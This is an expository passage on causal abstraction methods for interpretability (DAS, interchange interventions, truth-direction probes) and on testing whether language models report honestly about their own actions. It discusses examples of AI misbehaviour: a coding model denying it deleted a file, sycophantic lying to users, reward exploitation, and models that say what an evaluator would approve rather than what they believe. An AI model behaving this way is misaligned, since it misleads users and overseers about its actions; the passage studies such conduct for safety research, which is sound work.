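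The study therefore gives good evidence that Alpaca compared the price with each bound, at least relative to the alternatives tested. Wu and colleagues considered only four hypothesized models, and they note that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one. None of the four models explains Alpaca's errors, because all of them always answer correctly.

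### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

DAS requires a causal model and the correct output for every swap, which take a lot of work to produce. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to express activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher can then look for a feature that happens to match the variable of interest.

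Mueller and colleagues compared such methods on their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks: identifying which person in a sentence received something, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Contestants submit a site and a way of translating its activations into features, and the organisers run the swaps on a private test set. For the task about people, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

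DAS did best at locating causal variables, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. The comparison favours DAS in one respect, because its training optimises almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Still, the result is evidence against reading a variable such as "the model's own estimate" off an unsupervised dictionary without further checks.

Later in 2025, a workshop competition on the same benchmark improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions during training made substantial gains in locating variables. It is harder to say whether those gains reflect better descriptions of the models, because unrestricted maps rule out so little.

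### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes the hidden values (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries x to the output. h1 is also a copy of x, but it has no effect on the output. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input.

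Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h3 from the source gives the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 instead also gives 5. The source and the base differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the swap spreads this difference evenly over the two. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The same calculation works for every pair of numbers, so this direction has a perfect IIA. This happens because the swap moves information from h1, an unused copy of the input, into h2, a normally dormant unit that affects the output.

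Large models have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has a block called an MLP that expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it back to 768. At least 2,304 independent directions in the expanded vector have no effect on the block's output. The model then adds this output to the residual stream, the running vector that carries information from layer to layer.

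Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people and then name one of them again as the giver, so that the model has to name the recipient. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 Small keeps track of which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) contributes almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for name order in that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the log-odds favor the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect.

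| What the swap replaces | Reduction in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part without effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the name-copying components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

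Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and swapping the whole MLP vector has no useful effect. The residual stream direction passes both checks. Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem, even though the test sentences used new names, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

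In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, the developers of DAS (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) object to the word "illusion" and maintain that these are discoveries about how networks spread information over many dimensions. One of their arguments is that the check in the table can reject a good direction. In the three-unit example, h3 is plainly the right answer. But part of the h3 direction also has no effect on the output, and when they remove that part and swap along what remains, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

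This calculation leaves what remains of the direction shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code stretches it back to length 1 before the swap. Wu and colleagues expect the stretching to make the discrepancy worse, but here it restores the full effect, giving hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output. So the check does not single out the bad direction here, with or without the stretching. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

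Wu and colleagues also argue that an IIA of about 4%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, is a failure to find anything. They add that log-odds can mislead, because a drop in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with this much influence would together flip the answer. GPT-2 Small also starts from average odds of about 33 to 1 on this task, so halving its log-odds is not a trivial change.

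The reply is more convincing about another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model repeat the source's answer for one pair is easy to find, and it supports only the uninteresting causal model "return the source's answer".

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction without the concept of an "illusion". But the three-unit network shows that a high IIA is not always enough. This matters for honesty because a developer wants to know what produces a model's reports when nobody is intervening, and a dormant pathway plays no part in producing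 them.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a given position has to pass through it. They also recommend gathering evidence beyond a successful swap. For the name-order direction, they identified the components that write to it and checked that it resembled the direction the name-copying components respond to most strongly.

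### States that the network never reaches by itself

In the three-unit network, every input produces hidden values of the form (x, 0, x), so no input can produce (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates how often interventions create such states and when this matters.

Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r, and take a source state at (r, 0) and a base state at (0, r). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate swaps always stay inside a convex region only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found divergence in practice with three methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task.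 After intervention, the states were further from ordinary states than two samples of ordinary states were from each other.

They consider a divergence harmless to many claims if the later computation doesn't use it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 2 with 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never normally occurs alongside the rest of the state. But a change that has no effect on the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

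Divergence is harmful when it activates a mechanism that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, where the sign of y decides the answer. On all ordinary inputs h1 equals h2, so the two cancel and only h3 and h4 affect the answer. Let the base state be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h2 from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. This flips the answer to the source's, as if h2 carried the decision, even though h2 has no net effect in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but they also construct a case without it, in which an intervention activates a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input.

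An intervention can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extension of that case, the altered state gives the expected answer as long as a number representing the context stays below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gives an unrelated third answer, which ordinary states never produce while the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they average ordinary states in which the high-level variables have the values that the swap should produce. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. On the price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. They had to generate extra inputs because the original data rarely produced ordinary states with the right combination of values.

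They also used artificial data with ten classes to test a version of the penalty that covers only the dimensions DAS assigns to high-level variables. Training on this penalty instead of the usual DAS loss reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes outside the training data. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for about 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

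The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart. They advise researchers to report any divergence that affects later layers and to repeat their swaps in varied contexts, though nobody can test every context. A smaller divergence makes it less likely that a swap has activated a dormant mechanism, but does not rule this out, because even a slight change can switch on a unit close to its threshold.

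## What must hold before a state can be said to represent something

A successful interchange intervention supports the claim that part of a network plays the role of a variable in a small causal model. In the hand-built equality network, for instance, h3 and h4 together play the role of B2. That they represent "the second pair matches" is a further claim, because B2 would have the same causal role under any other name. A developer who labels a variable "the model's estimate of whether it deleted the file" also needs a reason for choosing that label.

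### Information, use and the possibility of error

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations R represents a property P in the context of a task. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues, one of whom is Harding, summarise them as follows:

- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
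- Misrepresentation: it is possible for R to misrepresent P.

The last criterion exists because a state that could never be wrong would be a strange sort of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that p only if p is true. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Looser notions of information allow for error. For example, a state can have high mutual information with X, which is roughly what a good probe score indicates, and still be wrong about X one time in ten.

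The equality circuit meets all three criteria. Suppose A3 and A4 record the expressions on two faces, with 1 for a smile. In ordinary runs, B2 is 1 exactly when the expressions match, and the circuit uses B2 to produce the right answer. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter forces B2 to 0, B2 wrongly indicates a mismatch and the circuit gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that h3 and h4 inherit this content because they have the causes and effects that the circuit assigns to B2. They assume that the inputs and outputs already mean something, and leave aside how they came to mean it.

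In a trained network, an interchange test checks both whether a state carries information about X and whether the network uses that information. Swapping in the state from another run can change the answer as predicted only if the state differs when X differs and later layers respond to the difference. But a swap can work through a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't use in ordinary runs, and in that case the test doesn't show that the network normally uses the information.

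Each swap also creates a misrepresentation. In the price task, the base price of 1.50 is below the lower bound of 2.50, but the copied state indicates that it is above the bound, and the network answers as if it were. The test therefore shows that the state can be wrong when someone tampers with it, but not that it is ever wrong on ordinary inputs, as an honest mistake would require.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that representations of truth don't need a separate criterion for misrepresentation, because any state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits the criterion, and objects to Harding's practice of defining representation relative to a task, because saying that a state represents X only in one task explains little about the system in general. This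 is a fair objection about explanation, but the evidence often supports only the narrower claim. For example, a swap experiment might show that a state carries "the file is gone" when a coding model plans its next command. It would take another experiment to show that the same state affects the model's answer when an auditor asks what happened.

### A better-fitting model with no errors

Suppose a trained network matches the equality circuit almost perfectly. For one mismatched pair, a square and a diamond, the units for B2 enter the state they normally have for matching pairs, and the network gives the wrong answer. One would naturally say that the network misrepresents the two shapes as the same.

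But there is a rival circuit in which B2 has the rule "the same, or a square and a diamond". It predicts everything the network does, including the wrong answer, so it fits better than the original circuit. Under the rival, B2 has the value it should have, so the network hasn't misrepresented anything. By the exact definition of abstraction, the network implements the rival and not the original. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an intermediate state can misrepresent something only if there is a reason to prefer some causal models over others that may be more accurate.

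This puzzle affects whether we judge a model to be honest. A coding model might destroy a file by saving another file over it, then deny having deleted anything. If the relevant state represents "I deleted a file", the state was wrong and the denial was an honest mistake. If it represents "I ran a delete command", the state was right, and the model's answer was accurate about something other than what the developer meant. A developer who just picks the causal model with the highest IIA will tend to choose the second description, because that description treats the network's errors as correct values of a different variable.

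Geiger and colleagues mention three possible reasons to prefer the original circuit, one of which is error correction. If the larger system tends to correct the wrong answer, the original circuit describes an ideal that the network is moving towards. For a language model, the most obvious correcting force is training, which may move the model towards a different ideal. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how developers fine-tune chat models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell that a file is gone, their ratings won't correct a state that is wrong about it, and might even push the state towards representing "a rater would think the file is gone".

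Simplicity is another reason to prefer the intended description, since "the same" is a shorter rule than "the same, or a square and a diamond". This works well against lists of exceptions, but some rivals are about as simple as the intended description. "Scientists accept it", for example, is hardly more complicated than "it is true". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that several other properties coincide with truth on any dataset researchers can use for testing, such as being accepted by the scientific community or being true and easy to verify online.

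The remaining reason is that the simpler circuit may predict new cases better. In this example it doesn't, because the two circuits agree on every pair except the square and the diamond. New cases help when the errors follow a pattern. A diamond is a square standing on its corner, so the network may also treat other rotated shapes as the same. If it does, "the same apart from rotation" predicts answers that the original circuit gets wrong, and it is reasonable to conclude that the state represented this all along. If no pattern turns up, treating the square and the diamond as the same remains an error.

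Prediction gives the most usable test of the three, especially when combined with a preference for short rules. It requires new cases where the rival descriptions disagree. If those descriptions are "true" and "scientists accept it", the cases are ones where the scientific consensus is wrong, and a developer will rarely have a list of them.

### What makes a state a belief

A state can represent "the file is gone" without being the model's estimate of whether the file is gone. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains this using propositional attitudes, which consist of a proposition and an attitude towards it. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, the attitude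 could still be one of several. The system could believe the proposition, have it as a goal, assign it a credence (a degree of belief, such as 0.25) or suppose it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers holds that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. They don't require a mind, so researchers can look for them in AI systems without first settling whether those systems have minds.

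An interchange test can distinguish attitudes, such as belief and supposition, only if the high-level model gives them different effects. Suppose a user writes, "Assume the backup failed. What should we do?" A state that carries "the backup failed" should affect the plan, just as a belief would. But it should not affect the answer to "Did the backup actually fail?" An experimenter who tests only the plan can't tell a supposition from a belief.

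Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone is too weak a condition, because many other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had sorted true from false statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

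**Coherence** means that the state respects logic and probability and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence. If it marks "Paris is in France" as very probable, it should mark the negation as very improbable. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to one. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be roughly as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

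**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the state works across domains, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently in each domain, but then nobody could read its estimate in a domain where the answer is unknown.

**Use** means that the state affects the output in the way a belief should. In one example, a person who wants to stay dry must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If pushing the model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella, this is evidence of use.

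An interchange test mainly tests use. Researchers can extend it to coherence and uniformity by keeping the same alignment map while they vary the wording and topic, much as Wu and colleagues did when they applied their price alignment to new ranges and answer formats. Use is especially hard to test for beliefs, because the effect a belief should have depends on what else is going on in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to tell the truth. Evidence that a state functions as a belief is therefore not evidence that the model reports it.

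### How a language model tracks what characters believe

The most detailed application of causal abstraction to beliefs so far is by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and in the basic version neither character sees what the other does. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing.

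Their hypothesised causal model works like a filing system:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second in the story.
2. It files each drink's ordering ID under the IDs of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it looks up their IDs and retrieves the ID of the matching drink.
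4. It uses the drink's ID to retrieve the word itself, such as "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the two retrievals lookbacks, because the network's attention mechanism goes back to an earlier word to fetch information stored there.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the right answer is "coffee". The source story changes the drinks and reverses the order, so Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle, and the right answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activation vector at the last token of the source prompt into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. If the vector already contains the answer, the network should output "tea". If it contains only the drink's ordering ID, which is "first" in the source story, the network should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer".

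Both predictions came true, at different depths. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 tested cases. "Beer" is the more informative result because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

Another experiment tested whether the network makes two copies of the ordering IDs, one stored with the drink and one used for the lookup. If it does, swapping the IDs at their origin should change both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. The answer should change only if the experimenter holds the copy stored with the drink fixed. The results matched these predictions, with the effect appearing at layers 20 to 34. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

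These results are strong evidence of information and use for the ordering IDs, at least in stories of this kind. Prakash and colleagues tested only stories that the model answered correctly, so the experiments don't show how the mechanism fails on its own. They repeated some of the swaps on BigToM, an independent set of more varied stories, and found the ordering IDs in similar layers but markedly different subspaces. The network seems to use the same method in both settings but store the variables in different directions. This is a failure of uniformity, because an alignment map from one setting can't simply be reused in the other.

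The beliefs in this study are those of Bob and Carla, characters in its stories. A reader can know what a character believes without sharing the belief, and a state that carries "Bob believes the bottle contains beer" similarly leaves open what the model itself treats as probable. In the basic stories, the causal model doesn't need a concept of belief, since it would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?"

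Belief matters more in the version where one character can watch the other. There, Prakash and colleagues found that the sentence about who can see whom produces another ID, which the model uses at later tokens to retrieve information about the observed character. They could not determine exactly what that information is. The study shows that causal abstraction can reveal how a large model tracks a belief that a story attributes to someone. Showing that a model reports honestly requires the same kind of evidence about the model's own estimates.

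### Causal tests of "truth" directions

Research on a model's own estimates has mostly looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found such a direction by comparing the average activations for true and false statements. They then, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe the experiment, asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the activations along this direction so that true statements looked false or the reverse, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. From this and other evidence, Marks and Tegmark concluded that language models at sufficient scale represent truth linearly.

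The intervention shows more than a probe can. But because the model's output is the word "True" or "False", the direction might carry the coming reply rather than an estimate that the model also uses for other purposes. An experiment like the one with the umbrella would separate these possibilities, because there the estimate affects a recommendation instead of a "True" or "False" reply.

Later work has mostly asked whether one direction can separate true from false statements on all topics. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one (chance is 0.5). Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of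 truth and transferred well to the other four.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer when a user who claimed expertise preferred another. Some of these changes could be sincere, since deferring to someone with a doctorate in the subject is often reasonable. In the second, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, and true statements counted as lies because they contradicted what the user expected. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score close to 0 under this labelling, so a score near 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation.

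A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one topic tends to find a mixture of them. They also found that the separation between sycophancy and other kinds of truth grows when developers turn a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

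Ying and colleagues ran their causal experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of a truth direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured the change in the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. On average, the topic-specific directions raised this value by 0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that a general direction may be useful for monitoring even though the model doesn't use it to produce its answers.

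If that is right, the general direction meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion, like the unused copy that a probe can detect. The evidence is still weak. The effects are small and are mostly changes in the model's confidence that don't flip its answers. All the questions were factual, which favours directions learned from factual statements. Steering is also a less precise test than an interchange intervention, because it has no source input to determine which answer should result.

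Whether a direction tracks truth also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on sentences of this form, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they scored negated sentences backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe at these layers apparently picks up something like "the city and the country go together", which matches truth only when the sentence isn't negated. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

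Even there, the directions did not transfer to harder tasks. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on it, but a probe trained on the task itself scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information. Poulis and colleagues cite similar findings from 2025. Bao and others found that truth directions transfer well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks, and Haller and others found that superficial changes to the text can disrupt them.

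Prompt wording may cause the most trouble for a developer who wants to question a model. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. The angle alone exaggerates the difference. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles between probes predict transfer only moderately well, because most dimensions of activation space hardly vary in practice. But transfer between the two wordings also got worse, with sharp drops at some layers for simple facts and a large gap for the counting tasks.

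Poulis and colleagues used only probes, so their results show which directions carry information about truth, but not which of them the model uses. To find out what a coding model estimates about its own actions, a developer would have to run swaps on questions about those actions, worded as an auditor would word them, because an alignment learned from bare statements about cities might not pick out the right state.

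## Writing honest reporting as a high-level model

To test a coding model's answers about its own actions, a developer first has to write down what an honest answer would depend on. Four variables are enough for a first version of this high-level model. The evidence is all the information available to the network, such as the log of the commands it ran. B, for belief, is the network's best guess at the answer, given that evidence. P, for pressure, covers anything that might push the answer away from B, such as a user who will be furious about a lost file. R is the report. One rule computes B from the evidence and the other sets R = B, so neither rule uses P.

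The high-level model makes two predictions that a developer can test with interchange interventions. Suppose the log shows a deletion and the user is calm in the base run, so the answer is "yes, I deleted it". In the source run, the file is intact and the user is furious. Copying B from the source run should change the answer to "no", while copying only P should leave it at "yes". A network that denies its mistakes to angry users fails the second test, because copying P changes its answer to "no".

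A network can easily pass the second test for the wrong reason, because any site with no effect on the answer passes it, even one unrelated to pressure. The developer has to show separately that the site carries information about pressure, for instance by finding that a swap there makes the reply more apologetic.

### Choices that the four variables conceal

Suppose the user writes, "I've just checked, and the file is still there." This remark is both evidence about the file and pressure to agree. If the developer counts it as pressure, a network that sensibly takes the user's word fails the test, but if the developer counts it as evidence, a network that gives in to every user passes. The sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues studied raise the same difficulty. The developer can't use the swaps to decide how to classify the remark, because working out what any swap should do already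 requires that classification.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more generally that a causal model makes testable predictions only together with an interpretation, which states which real actions count as which interventions. Its example is an intervention to "increase honesty" in a language model. Developers could do this with human feedback or other training procedures, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. If a prediction fails, the causal model may be wrong, or the action may not have been the intended intervention. For the four-variable model, the developer should therefore state in advance which changes to a prompt, or to the activations, count as changing only P.

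The developer also has to decide what values B can take. If the only values are "deleted" and "not deleted", B can't represent a network that has no idea which is true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods meant to extract a language model's own judgement of what is true without human labels for the task. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, for which they wanted intermediate scores. All the methods gave scores about as confident for the value judgements as for the maths. A two-valued B would build the same false confidence into the high-level model.

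### A formal definition of honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty with causal influence diagrams, which are causal models that also contain an agent's decisions and the utilities that represent its reward. In one example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The reports don't include whether the sun was shining, so this variable is latent for the AI, meaning that the AI can't observe it directly, though it may be able to infer it from the measurements.

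The definition needs two causal models. One describes the world as it is, and the other describes the world as the agent takes it to be. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y equals y in the world. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

Pr_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′.

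An agent is honest if all its answers are honest, including its answers after any change in the distribution of inputs.

Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to show that an honest answer can be false either because the speaker lacks information or because the speaker has enough information but a bad model of the world. The first referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats their call on an occasion when they are wrong. The second has linesmen who are always right, but believes they have taken bribes and overrules them.

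Under the definition, an honest network reports its best guess rather than its degree of confidence. A network that gives "deleted" a probability of 0.51 must answer "deleted" to be honest, and at 0.49 it must answer "not deleted". Friedl and colleagues note that interpreting a question differently, for example as a request for a probability, would require a different definition.

In the four-variable model, B is this best guess, and the definition requires R to equal it. The definition doesn't need to mention pressure, because an answer that matches the best guess in every situation can't have given way to pressure in any of them. But a report that is honest in this sense can be ungrounded, since it can match the best guess without depending on it. The rule R = B in a causal model requires the report to be both honest and grounded, because it also predicts the value of R when an experimenter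 intervenes to set B.

For simplicity, the definition assumes that the world's model and the agent's model have the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The second assumption excludes a coding model that misreads its own log, although a developer would want to know about that error.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information. The proof uses an earlier theorem by two of them, Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must have a nearly accurate model of its environment if it earns nearly the maximum reward however that environment shifts. If the observations determine Y, the true value has probability 1 in the world's model. The agent's model then gives that value a probability of at least 1 minus an error that shrinks as the agent's reward approaches the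 maximum. Once the error is below ½, the agent's best guess is the true value.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, that decision affects only the agent's reward, and the best policy depends on the distribution of inputs. A coding agent makes a long series of decisions, and the deletion that a developer asks about is one of them. To apply the theorem, the developer would have to treat the agent's earlier actions as facts about the environment.

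### The latent-knowledge problem and the impossibility theorem

Training can't reliably reward true answers to questions that nobody can check, so rewarding true answers may not be enough to make an AI honest, even if capable agents are honest exactly when they are truthful. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to find a training strategy that makes an AI report what it knows. They contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the AI represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence they can see. Friedl and colleagues use the more general term "evaluation simulator" because the judge may be an automated system.

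In the main example, an AI learns to label code as correct or incorrect from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if the engineer labels every training example correctly, the AI could have learned either to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two policies give different labels only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The engineer may also make predictable mistakes when labelling the training data, such as approving any code with tidy comments. An agent that maximises its reward then has to approve code with tidy comments even when it believes the code is broken. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes such learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal for the reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

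Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case of an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. It assumes that:

- the reward is 1 when the agent's answer agrees with the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise;
- the evaluator is always right on the training distributions, but wrong on at least one other distribution;
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

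Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same policies are optimal for both goals throughout training, so training may produce an agent with the second goal. Outside training, the goals require different answers wherever the evaluator is wrong.

This theorem depends mainly on its assumption of indifference. Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests, it assumes that nothing in the procedure separates the two candidates, and concludes that the procedure may deliver the wrong one. It gives no probability for that outcome. Real training is more likely to produce some policies than others that earn the same reward. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, review evidence that neural networks tend to learn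 simple functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its mistakes but copy others. The outcome therefore depends on whether "say what is true" or "say what the evaluator would say" is simpler for a given network, which may vary with the kind of error.

Training on behaviour can therefore work well without any guarantee. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a model with a second, "honest" persona that reports on the first. On a test model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in its reward, the persona detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy. In many cases it listed the exploits even when activated on an empty conversation, which it had never been trained to do. According to the paper, the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts, since another model generated its training data. These results are consistent with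 the theorem because the researchers knew the right answers.

Harris and colleagues accept that a model may learn to simulate its evaluator and try to exploit this. They tell the model during training what kind of evaluator it faces, then describe an ideal evaluator when they deploy it. In one small experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which was labeled in the prompt. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

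Models trained without labels approved 47.9% of the wrong answers, about as many as the original model. Models trained with labels approved 21.6% on average over nine runs, but three of those runs showed no real improvement. The experiment is also easier than the problem it is meant to address. Whenever approval earned less than 1, the training reward already favoured the right verdict, so the model only had to continue a trend it had seen. Even if the method works, the model still reports an evaluator's judgement, although it would have to use its own best guess to simulate an ideal evaluator.

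The theorem covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Two networks that answer identically in training may differ inside, so a strategy that rewards one internal structure over another may favour one of them. But suppose a developer reads B from the activations and penalises any report that differs from the reading. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the report, as the developer intends, or by changing the state that the reading relies on. The theorem also doesn't limit what a developer can learn by examining a finished network, and causal abstraction is a way to examine one.

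### Testing the honest model against its rival

The developer can write the evaluation simulator as a rival high-level model. It has the same evidence and the same variables B, P and R, plus a variable E for what the evaluator would judge correct. Its rule for the report is R = E.

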